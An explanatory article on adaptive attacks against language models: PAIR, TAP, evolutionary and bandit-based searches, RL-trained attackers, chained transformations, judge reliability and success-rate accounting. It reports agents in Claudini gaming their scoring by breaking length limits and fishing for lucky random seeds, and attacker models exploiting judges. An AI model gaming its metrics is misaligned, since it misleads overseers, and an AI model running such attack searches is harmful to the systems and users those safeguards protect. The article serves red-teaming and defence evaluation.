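# Adaptive attacks on language models: choosing attempts from earlier responses, combining transformations, and counting the cost

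## What is an adaptive attack on a language model?

In an adaptive attack on a language model, the attacker tries to get past the model's safeguards by adjusting to the system instead of working through a fixed list of inputs. The attacker can adjust during the attack, by reading an answer and rewriting the next message, or beforehand, by studying the defence and building an input to defeat it. Developers and outside researchers run such attacks to estimate how well the safeguards would hold against someone who keeps trying after a refusal.

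### The parties and their goals

The attacker wants a particular result from the target model, which is the language model under attack and any defences around it, such as a filter on incoming messages or a check on the answer before the user sees it. Researchers also call it the "victim" or "defender". Many attackers use another language model, the attacker model, to propose an input, read the reply and revise the input. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether a reply counts as a success.

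Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, used all of these. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024 that anyone can download. They chose Mistral-7B as the attacker model because it refuses to help with this kind of testing less often than the two targets do. A classifier judged every response and counted it as a success only if it was itself an instance of the harmful behaviour, not if it merely discussed the behaviour or argued against it. The attacker model needed the same rule in its instructions. Without it, the attacker model drifted towards easier requests, such as asking the target to rebut a position instead of argue for it, and the target complied by writing something harmless.

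Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker plants text in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains instructions in white text, invisible to the user, to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. Both attacks work because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model must decide which parts to obey from that text alone. Writers use these terms differently, and Bayoumi and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the "direct" form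 of prompt injection.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. An attacker who gets harmful answers to 135 of 300 requests has an ASR of 45%, however many tries each request took. Some publications calculate the rate differently. Anthropic, for example, reports it for its browser assistant as a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. If one of a hundred attempts at the same task succeeds, this method gives a rate of 1%, whereas scoring by task would count the task as a success for the attacker.

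### What the attacker can see

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports attacks that broke twelve published defences, distinguishes three levels of access. With full access to the internals ("white-box"), the attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change any quantity inside the model or at its output. The attacker can therefore calculate which change looks promising before sending anything. With access to output scores, the attacker sends inputs and receives the probabilities, or similar scores, that the model gives to possible outputs. When the model refuses, these scores may show that it came close to complying. With access to generated text only, the attacker sees just the finished reply, which is roughly the position of an ordinary chatbot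 user.

An attacker who sees only the response text may not be able to tell whether the attack worked. In a jailbreak, the attacker can usually tell by reading the answer. Prompt injection can be harder. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) points out that the response looks like an ordinary answer, so the attacker cannot tell from it whether the planted instruction survived. The experimenters gave their text-only attacker a judge, a Claude Opus model that read each response and reported whether the attempt had survived. A real attacker would have to build such a judge. The text-only and white-box attackers succeeded at rates within sampling noise of each other, but with only 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

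Knowing how a defence works is different from having access to the model. An attacker may have read a full description of a filter but see only the text the model returns, or may have the model's parameters but know nothing about the filter a company has added. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean slightly different things. They preferred to list what an attacker might have: the architecture, the parameters, the training method, the training data, the random numbers the defence draws, and permission to send queries.

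### Three senses of "adaptive"

Write *q* for the harmful request, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the candidates (the complete inputs that the attacker sends), and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the responses. In a fixed suite, the *t*-th candidate depends only on the request and its place in the list:

*x*ₜ = *f*(*q*, *t*)

Here, *f* is fixed before the test begins. It might be a list of fifty templates, each with a gap for the request. The formula doesn't use the model's responses, so a tester can send all the candidates at once or in any order.

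In a response-adaptive attack the next candidate depends on everything that has happened so far:

*x*ₜ = *A*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁)

*Transient Turn Injection* (2026) uses nearly the same notation, with *A* replaced by an attacker model that writes the next prompt from the accumulated prompts and responses. *A* can also be a search algorithm or a person, may involve chance, and does not have to use the whole record. For example, the attacker model of Bayoumi and colleagues received only the last six attempts, with each reply cut to its first 500 characters. An attack is response-adaptive if a different response could have led to a different next candidate. In such an attack, the attacker has to wait for each response before writing the next candidate.

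Best-of-N sampling looks similar from the outside, since it too keeps trying until something works. Its formula is closer to that of the fixed suite:

*x*ₜ = *g*(*q*, *ε*ₜ), stopping at the first success or after *N* candidates

Here *ε*ₜ is a fresh random draw, which might set the capitalisation or the order of some words. The attacker uses the responses only to decide when to stop. After thirty-nine refusals, the fortieth candidate comes from the same distribution as the first. The ASR still rises with *N*, because each further draw is another chance to succeed.

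A defence-adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues use "adaptive" in this sense for an attack that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, that takes advantage of knowledge of the defence, and that is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do). In the notation above, the attacker chose *f*, *g* or *A* based on knowledge of the defence. Defence-adaptivity describes how a procedure was designed rather than how it runs, so an attack that follows any of the three formulas can be defence-adaptive.

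A defence-adaptive attack can use a fixed list of queries. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tests a defence against users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions. The experimenters had GPT-5.4 write thirty queries of each of four types, aimed at different components of the defence, and called them "targeted adaptive queries". Each query is adapted to the defence, but none depends on an earlier response. The attacker of Bayoumi and colleagues, by contrast, revises its attempts using earlier responses and has no other information about the defence.

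All three kinds of attack are called "adaptive". Anthropic uses the word for a "Best-of-N" attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment and "tries and combines" techniques already known to work, but its description does not specify whether a failed attempt influences the next one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses it for evaluations with attacks developed for one particular model. CAISI's testers developed attacks against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one set of tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. CAISI tested repetition separately, and the average success rate on a group of five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when it ran each attack 25 times. That model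 is long out of date. Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate against the later Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, but it used a different setting and attacker and counted each attack individually, so the two results do not measure progress between the models.

An experiment can also separate these senses of "adaptive". Bayoumi and colleagues reran their attack on Qwen with the replies hidden, so that the attacker model learned only that each attempt had failed. Since the attack stops at the first success, that message is always the same and carries no information about the target. The attacker could still look at its own earlier attempts and avoid repeating them, which pure best-of-N sampling cannot do, but it was no longer response-adaptive. Out of 100 requests to the undefended model, a single prompt from a fixed benchmark succeeded on 33, ten attempts without replies on 70, and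 ten attempts with replies on 72. With the strongest defence, the counts were 11, 41 and 48. At least for this target, most of the improvement over a single prompt came from trying repeatedly rather than from seeing the replies. Neither difference between hidden and visible replies was statistically significant, and an attacker model of this size may be poor at learning from refusals.

### A filter that blocks one word

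Suppose a cooking assistant has a filter that refuses any message containing the word "banana", regardless of capitalisation. An attacker wants a recipe for banana bread, which the assistant would supply if the message reached it. A fixed suite of twelve polite, urgent and unusually capitalised requests fails completely because every request contains the word. Running the same suite again next week will give the same result, and the filter's developer may conclude that the filter works.

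A best-of-N attacker makes copies of the sentence "Please give me a banana bread recipe" and, in each copy, replaces one random letter with a different one. Six of the sentence's thirty letters are in "banana", so on average one copy in five misspells that word and gets through to an assistant that can understand the misspelling. Success therefore takes an average of five target calls, where a target call is one response from the target model, including refusals. The attacker never learns what caused the failures, so a request for banana pudding requires a new random search.

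A response-adaptive attacker first asks plainly for a banana bread recipe and is refused. The attacker leaves out "bread" and is refused again, then leaves out only "banana" and gets a recipe for ordinary bread. The attacker now knows to avoid "banana", so the fourth message asks for bread made with the long yellow fruit, and the model provides the recipe. If the filter had blocked "bread" instead, the same procedure would have revealed that.

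A defence-adaptive attacker has read the filter's rule and asks for the long yellow fruit without needing to see a response first. If the developer then blocks "yellow fruit" as well, this attacker fails every time until they read the new rule. The misspellings still get through, and a response-adaptive attacker can look for another description. If the developer instead makes the filter catch misspellings, the best-of-N attack stops working but the other two still work. A low success rate for one kind of attacker is therefore weak evidence about how often the others will succeed.

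### The rule from cryptography and the image classifiers

Both main senses of "adaptive" have a counterpart in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers also distinguish an attacker who must choose all test messages in advance from one who chooses each message after seeing the previous results. The difference can matter a great deal. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could gradually recover encrypted content by sending a server messages chosen based on its earlier replies, even if those replies revealed only whether each message had the right format.

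Machine learning researchers took up Kerckhoffs's rule after a run of failures with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such pictures and defeated all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of the altered images in a set of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attack by someone who did know, aimed directly at the defended network, succeeded every time, though it needed changes about 10% larger. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against attacks built for them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

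The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow, which hid the classifier's weakness without removing it. Using substitutes for the missing gradients, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They also pointed out that a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, because an attacker with full access to the model's internals can always ignore them. If the white-box attack does worse, it is probably malfunctioning, and the defence's score is probably too high.

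In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the output with the expected one.

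By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017, but these evaluations were still inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known tools to get past all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. A common fault was that designers had tested their defence with an attack that others had built against an earlier one, without changing it to suit the new defence, so the attack was no longer defence-adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own tuning.

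In attacks on image models, a person fitted a program to the defence, and the program then followed the gradient, which worked better than anything a human could do by hand. Gradients are harder to use on language models because text is discrete and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommended attacks in which a program or a person rewrites the text directly.

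## How do attackers use earlier responses to choose the next attempt?

An attacker who rewrites text directly has no gradient to follow, so they need another way to choose the next rewording after a refusal. Nasr and colleagues describe most methods as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them by sending them to the target model and judging the responses, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever generates the next candidates.

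This loop splits the function *A* from the previous section into parts. Write *M*ₜ for the record that the attacker holds before attempt *t*. Then:

*x*ₜ = *P*(*q*, *M*ₜ)

*s*ₜ = *J*(*q*, *y*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

Here *P* is the proposer, *J* is the judge, *s*ₜ is the judge's score, and *U* is the rule for deciding what to keep. Attacks differ mainly in what the record *M* contains and how much information *s*ₜ carries. The record may be a transcript, a pool of candidates, a table of success counts, the parameters of a trained model, or a person's memory.

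### Refining one attempt at a time

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model receives the harmful request with some general instructions and writes a candidate prompt. The target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The program then adds the candidate, answer and score to the attacker model's conversation, which serves as the record of earlier attempts. The attacker model uses this record to write a new candidate, along with an assessment of how it improves on the earlier ones. The target model receives each candidate in a new conversation, so its input contains no sign that someone has been asking for the same thing repeatedly.

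PAIR runs several of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. With *N* streams of at most *K* attempts each, it makes at most *N* × *K* calls to the target for a request. The attacker can divide the same number of calls into a few long streams or many short ones, and Chao and colleagues found that short ones worked better. Against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, success was most likely on the first or second attempt in a stream, and further attempts brought diminishing gains. In streams of more than fifty attempts, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself and performance fell.

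The first attempt in a stream comes before any response, so feedback can't explain a success there. PAIR is the standard example of an attack that learns from refusals, but part of its success comes from starting many new streams. Consistent with this, a later experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues found that their attacker did almost as well when the replies were hidden from it.

PAIR's success also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it less effective. All the targets in that study are now out of date. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR against newer small commercial models. Within ten calls to the target, it succeeded on 22% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2% of requests to Claude Haiku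 5.5.

### Searching a tree of attempts

A stream that starts with a poor idea may use all its attempts refining that idea. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker model writes several variations of each attempt and an evaluator model prunes them twice in each round. The evaluator first removes the variations that look unlikely to work, before any are sent. It then scores the target model's answers to the rest, and only the best candidates go through to the next round.

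*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a standard technique that extends a limited number of partial solutions at each step. In this description, the check before sending removes candidates that have drifted from the original request, and the evaluator gives scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is a success.

Suppose the attacker starts with three attempts and writes four variations of each, making twelve candidates. If the evaluator removes five as off-topic, the round uses seven target calls. The three candidates with the highest-scoring answers become the starting points for the next round, and the attacker model receives the history of the branch it is extending. PAIR corresponds to a single branch of this tree with no pruning.

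Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effects of branching and pruning separately. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but only on 48% when the attacker model wrote one variation at a time. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many target calls. Branching therefore mainly raised the success rate, while pruning mainly reduced the number of target calls, at least on that older model. Tan and colleagues tested newer models and found that TAP was still the strongest of the three older methods they tried, with success rates of 62% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 15% on Claude Haiku 5.5.

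### Evolving a pool of candidates

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts. In each round the program picks a few, a model called the mutator rewrites or merges them, and the results join the pool with their scores. Without some safeguard, near-copies of one early success can fill the pool, and the search may stop finding anything new.

In their 2025 attack, Nasr and colleagues keep the pool varied by dividing it into cells according to each candidate's length and how much it differs from the others. Each cell keeps only its best candidate, so a long attempt competes with other long attempts, and an unusual one can survive with a middling score. The mutator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a mix of these winners and randomly chosen candidates, each with its score and written feedback. The search could query the target up to 800 times per test scenario, but it usually stopped improving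 after 100 to 200 queries. A simpler algorithm with one undivided pool did worse in a few settings, though Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, preserve variety through the selection probabilities instead. Their program groups earlier candidates by score and draws from group *i* with probability

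*p*ᵢ = (1 − *ε*) · exp(*s*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*) + *ε*/*K*

where *s*ᵢ is the group's score and *K* is now the number of groups. The exponential term favours high scores, and favours them more strongly when *τ* is small. The term *ε*/*K* guarantees every group a minimum chance, so the program occasionally returns to attempts that did badly.

Each candidate in this attack is an entire simulated conversation, which the program sends to the target model in one call. A judge grades the harm in the answer from 0 to 5. Against gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the search found an answer graded 4 or higher for 90% of 50 requests. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then sent forty of the most successful attacks, unchanged, to other models. By the same standard, 70% of them worked on GPT-5 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. Because these attacks were a fixed suite, the low figure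 for Claude does not show how well the search would work if it could read Claude's responses.

### Choosing seeds as a bandit problem

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. The program starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates. It picks one, has a model rewrite it, shorten it, extend it or cross it with another, and tries the result. It adds the new templates that work to the pool and discards the rest.

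The program has to divide its calls between seeds that have already worked and seeds it has hardly tried. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each option its average result so far plus a bonus for being little tested:

score = mean + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

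Here *t* is the total number of calls so far and *n* is the number spent on that option. Suppose an attacker has made 20 calls with three classes of attempt:

| Class of attempt | Successes | Mean | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Translations | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Role-plays | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The attacker tries translations next. Role-plays have the same success rate, but that rate is more certain because it comes from ten tries rather than five, so another test would teach the attacker less. Paraphrases have never worked, but they rank above role-plays for the same reason. If the next two translations fail, their record becomes 1 of 7 and their score drops to 1.08. By then the score for paraphrases has risen to 1.11 because *t* has grown, so the attacker goes back to paraphrases.

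With so few calls, the bonus outweighs any difference in the success rates, and the rule comes close to trying everything in turn. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the bonus by a constant. Halving the bonus in this example would move role-plays ahead of paraphrases. They also divide by *n* + 1 instead of *n*, which lets the program score a seed it has never tried.

UCB can still concentrate on the descendants of whichever seed succeeds first. GPTFuzzer's preferred rule arranges the seeds in a family tree and moves down from the root, choosing the child with the best UCB score at each step. It sometimes stops early and mutates an older seed, and it gives less reward for successes many generations below the root.

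Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, allowing each rule 50,000 calls to the target. Each new template took 100 calls, one for each of 100 questions. The best single template worked on 37% of the questions when the program picked seeds at random, 29% when it took them in turn, 55% with UCB and 60% with the tree. They chose the best template and measured it on the same questions, which inflates all four figures. The rules that used earlier results still did much better than those that ignored them.

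### Training the attacker model

The attacks described so far change only the attacker model's input. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely.

In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model sends a candidate, sees the defended system's output and a score, reflects on both, and tries again, for five rounds. The best of the five scores becomes the reward for that session. For each test case the program runs 32 such sessions and compares them with a method called GRPO. In its usual form, GRPO gives session *i* the weight

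*a*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the session's reward. Training then makes the text of sessions with positive weights more likely and that of sessions with negative weights less likely. If 31 sessions earn 0 and one earns 0.4, the model moves towards whatever it wrote in that one. If all 32 earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing.

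Data Sentinel is a detector that checks whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret word. Early in training against it, the attacker model's simple attempts all received low scores. About midway, the attacker model found a few attempts that got partly past the detector, and it then improved rapidly. Scores rose more smoothly against other defences. The scoring helped because it used the probabilities that the system gave to the output the attacker wanted. An attacker who sees only text doesn't have those probabilities.

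### Carrying strategies to the next request

PAIR and TAP start from nothing with each harmful request, whereas the attack described in *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) builds a library of strategies to reuse. When one attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a summarising model describes the difference between them as a general strategy, and the program stores it with the response to the earlier attempt. On a later request, the program looks for stored responses similar to the target model's latest one and passes the strategies that helped in those cases to the attacker model, which can combine them. Building the library takes repeated exchanges among several models. *AutoDAN-Turbo* lists this computing requirement as a limitation, though an attacker who loads a finished library avoids it.

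The 2026 attack by Tan and colleagues switches between a few strategies written in advance, and its design focuses on when to switch. Their judge, a model called Jev, outputs probabilities instead of written verdicts. It estimates the probability that a response engages with the harmful request and rates how specific the response is from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the two numbers. A response that very likely engages (0.9) but is vague (0.2) scores 0.18. A plain refusal scores close to zero, however specific its wording.

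The program runs several threads, each with its own history. If a response engages with the request and beats the thread's best score, the attacker model tries to fix the response's main weakness, either vagueness or incompleteness. Otherwise the thread switches strategy. A thread that has tried every strategy and is still stuck restarts from the best point any thread has reached.

These rules seem to do some of the work that PAIR and TAP leave to the attacker model. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B, TAP's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, while their own attack's rate fell from 86% to 78%. They tested this on one target with 100 requests, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

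### Trial and error by people

People follow the same loop without writing it down. Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt injection competition with more than 500 participants, who could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool use as it ran. A failed attempt might therefore show them where the assistant had flagged the injected text as suspicious or stopped following it. Part of the prize money went to whoever found the shortest successful text for each challenge, which gave participants a reason to keep revising after they had succeeded.

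At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who individually tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

### What makes a response informative

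An attacker can use failed attempts to choose the next one only if it can tell which failures came closer to success. A judge that reports only success or failure gives every attempt the same score until one succeeds, and Nasr and colleagues point out that this makes the search essentially random. They added a critic model that grades each failure from 1 to 10. GPTFuzzer gets a similar effect from a yes-or-no judge by trying each template on 100 questions, since a template that works on three of them looks more promising than one that works on none.

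An attacker can also use a detector's confidence scores to compare failed attempts. If a filter blocks any input it rates above 0.5, and three attempts score 0.99, 0.93 and 0.71, all three fail, but the attacker can tell from the scores which changes brought the input closer to the threshold. If the system reported only that it had blocked them, the attempts would look equally bad. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of four detectors protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. It got past three of them in at least 90% of scenarios and the fourth in 71%. The same search did at least as well against defences that only add instructions and produce no confidence score, so these results do not show how much the scores helped.

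The way a target model avoids answering can also help an attacker choose the next attempt. If the model objects to one detail, the attacker might remove it. An answer to a harmless reading of the question suggests that the request may have been too indirect. Tan and colleagues' judge sorts responses into seven categories, including plain refusals, refusals that offer a safer alternative, and answers to a harmless version of the request.

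A target model that returns the same sentence every time removes these clues, much as Bayoumi and colleagues did when they hid the replies from their attacker. Identical refusals protect less when some messages get through. They hide the reason for each decision, but an attacker can still send harmless test messages and compare which ones pass, as in the banana example.

### How an attack can exploit its judge

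The loop favours attempts with high scores, but a high score doesn't always mean the answer was harmful. Chao and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with three experts' labels on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 labelled 16% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 7% of the real successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled 7% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 47% of the real ones. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred undercounting successes to reporting false ones.

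A small rate of false successes adds up when an attacker keeps trying until one attempt is scored as a success. If the judge had a 7% chance of wrongly accepting each failed answer, independently of the others, an attack that failed twenty times would still have a 77% chance of recording a success (1 − 0.93²⁰). This calculation is only a rough guide because a judge's errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of answer. Clustering can make the problem worse, because a search that rewards high scores will drift towards those kinds of answer.

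Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker model exploit its scoring while attacking StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions inside the data it processes. The attacker model had to make the target output a particular piece of text, and in one setup it could also choose the text. It soon began repeating a single string. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score went up, but this didn't show whether StruQ worked. Nasr and colleagues checked their reported attacks by hand to rule out such successes.

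Another precaution is to use one judge during the search and a different one to score the final result. Tan and colleagues did this with two separate evaluators. When they also used Jev, the judge that guides their search, to filter the final answers, their attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 1%. This drop is expected because the search selects answers that Jev rates as harmful. An attack that ran with the filter in place might instead find harmful answers that Jev does not flag.

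### Ordinary prompt optimisers

Attackers can repurpose prompt optimisers, which developers use to repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the versions that score best on some task. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers from DSPy, a widely used open-source toolkit, and replaced the usual measure of quality with a "danger score". GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (detailed help with serious harm), and the optimisers searched for instructions that would raise the average score over 150 harmful questions.

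The average danger score of Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79 with the most effective optimiser, called SIMBA. SIMBA also produced the largest increase on the other three models:

| Target model | Before | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |

These are average grades, so 0.79 does not mean the attack worked on 79% of the questions. The optimisers also rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message. Someone who runs an open model or builds an application on a commercial one can change those instructions, but an ordinary chatbot user cannot.

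GPT-5.1 guided the optimisers and also scored the results, which could have allowed the kind of exploitation seen with StruQ. Shamsi and colleagues read 25 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the scores. An increase as large as Qwen's is therefore unlikely to be mostly an artefact, but 25 answers are too few to show whether a difference like Gemini's is real.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

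*Claudini* (2026) applies the same loop to the attack algorithms themselves. AI agents such as Claude Code received a library of more than thirty published attacks, a script for scoring new ones and a fixed computing budget. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it, and used its score to plan the next one. The best new algorithms outperformed all the published ones, including on targets the agents had not seen during development. Algorithms developed on small, unrelated models also worked against a larger model that Meta's researchers had trained to resist prompt injection.

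The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of known attacks and adjusting the settings. They rarely produced new ideas, and agents that started with only one published attack did much worse. The agents also exploited their scoring. After running out of real improvements, one started breaking the limit on the length of the attack text and searching for random numbers that happened to raise its score. This improved its development scores but not its results on the held-out targets.

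*Claudini* shows that agents can now do much of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues thought no one could automate. It recommends attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. But the algorithms it reports all rely on gradients, so an attacker can run them only on a model whose parameters are available.

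## What happens when several transformations are combined?

The agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by combining parts of known attacks. An attacker who only rewrites text can similarly combine transformations, such as translating a request, putting it into a cipher or turning it into a scene in a story. Each may work poorly alone. Whether two work better together depends on how the attacker combines them, their order, and the defence they are used against.

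### Union, chain and search

Suppose an attacker has a request *q* and two transformations, *T*₁ and *T*₂. In a union, the attacker sends *T*₁(*q*) and *T*₂(*q*) as separate candidates and succeeds if either works. In a chain, the attacker applies *T*₂ to the output of *T*₁ and sends the result, *T*₂(*T*₁(*q*)), as one candidate. The attacker can also wrap a search around a single transformation by sending many candidates that all use *T*₁. These candidates may differ in wording, or they may be the same text sent repeatedly to a model whose answers vary.

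If *T*₁ works on 30 of 100 requests and *T*₂ on 20, their union works on at least 30 and at most 50, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The chain might work on none of the 100 or on all of them, because it produces a text that neither transformation produces alone. For each request, a union of two takes up to two target calls, a chain takes one, and a search takes as many as the attacker allows.

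The cooking assistant with a filter on the word "banana" shows how a chain of transformations can go wrong. One transformation replaces the name of a fruit with a description, and another spells every word backwards. Each gets past the filter on its own. If the attacker reverses the words first, the describing step receives "ananab" and finds no fruit to describe, so the chain has the same effect as reversal alone. If the attacker describes the fruit first, both changes take effect, but the assistant receives a whole sentence of words like "wolley" and "tiurf" and may not understand the request.

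### What a union adds

Different transformations often work on different requests, so trying several on each request can succeed on many more requests than using only the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR with each of its three instruction templates on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, 69% of the requests succeeded with the best single template, and 88% succeeded with at least one of the three.

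They also tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a made-up code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 36 configurations succeeded on 17% of requests and the average configuration on under 3%, but at least one configuration succeeded on 43% of requests. A defender who saw only the 17% figure would be unaware of most of the requests on which the attack can succeed.

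Reaching 43% with the union took up to 36 target calls per request, while reaching 17% took one. In the PAIR experiment, some of the gain may have come from repeated attempts rather than from the variety of templates, since PAIR's attacker model writes something different each time it runs. Maple and colleagues ran each template with a single stream, so their results do not show how much two more runs of the best template would have added.

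Counting a request as a success if any of several attempts works also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 requests into each of four languages with little training data, sent them to three small open models, and counted successes this way. Keyword matching, which accepts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 96%. A language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. The experimenters read the 50 answers selected for one of the models and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

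### How quickly chains multiply

A union of twelve transformations needs at most twelve calls for each request. Chains are far more numerous, because each choice of transformations can come in several orders. With *n* transformations and no repeats, the number of chains of length *k* is

*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *k* + 1)

For twelve transformations and a test set of 520 requests, the numbers grow as follows:

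| Length of chain | Number of chains | Target calls to test each chain once on every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6,240 |
| 2 | 132 | 68,640 |
| 3 | 1,320 | 686,400 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 6,177,600 |

Some orders of transformations make no sense, which slightly reduces the number of possible chains. Trying every pair is still barely feasible for a tester, and an attacker with a limited number of calls can try only a small fraction of the triples, so the attacker has to pick chains at random or learn which ones are worth trying.

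### Picking chains at random

In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) chained text transformations chosen at random from a set of twenty, including ciphers, Morse code, reversed words and repeated vowels. Each has an inverse, so a program can encode a request with any chain and decode the answer by undoing the steps in reverse order. The prompt explains the chain to the target model by showing how a harmless sentence changes at each step.

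Twenty transformations give 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. Huang excluded some unworkable orders, such as reordering the words after converting the text to binary, leaving thousands of chains. For each of 320 HarmBench requests, the program drew 25 chains at random and counted a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. The success rate was 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88% for GPT-4o and 91% for Claude 3 Opus. This attack is a form of best-of-N sampling because the program chooses each chain without using the earlier responses, although Huang calls it adaptive.

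A single random chain of transformations had a low success rate, so the attack succeeded mostly by trying many. If each chain had an independent 7% chance of working on a given request, at least one of 25 chains would work on 84% of requests (1 − 0.93²⁵). An attacker can therefore succeed with many weak chains, as long as they fail on different requests.

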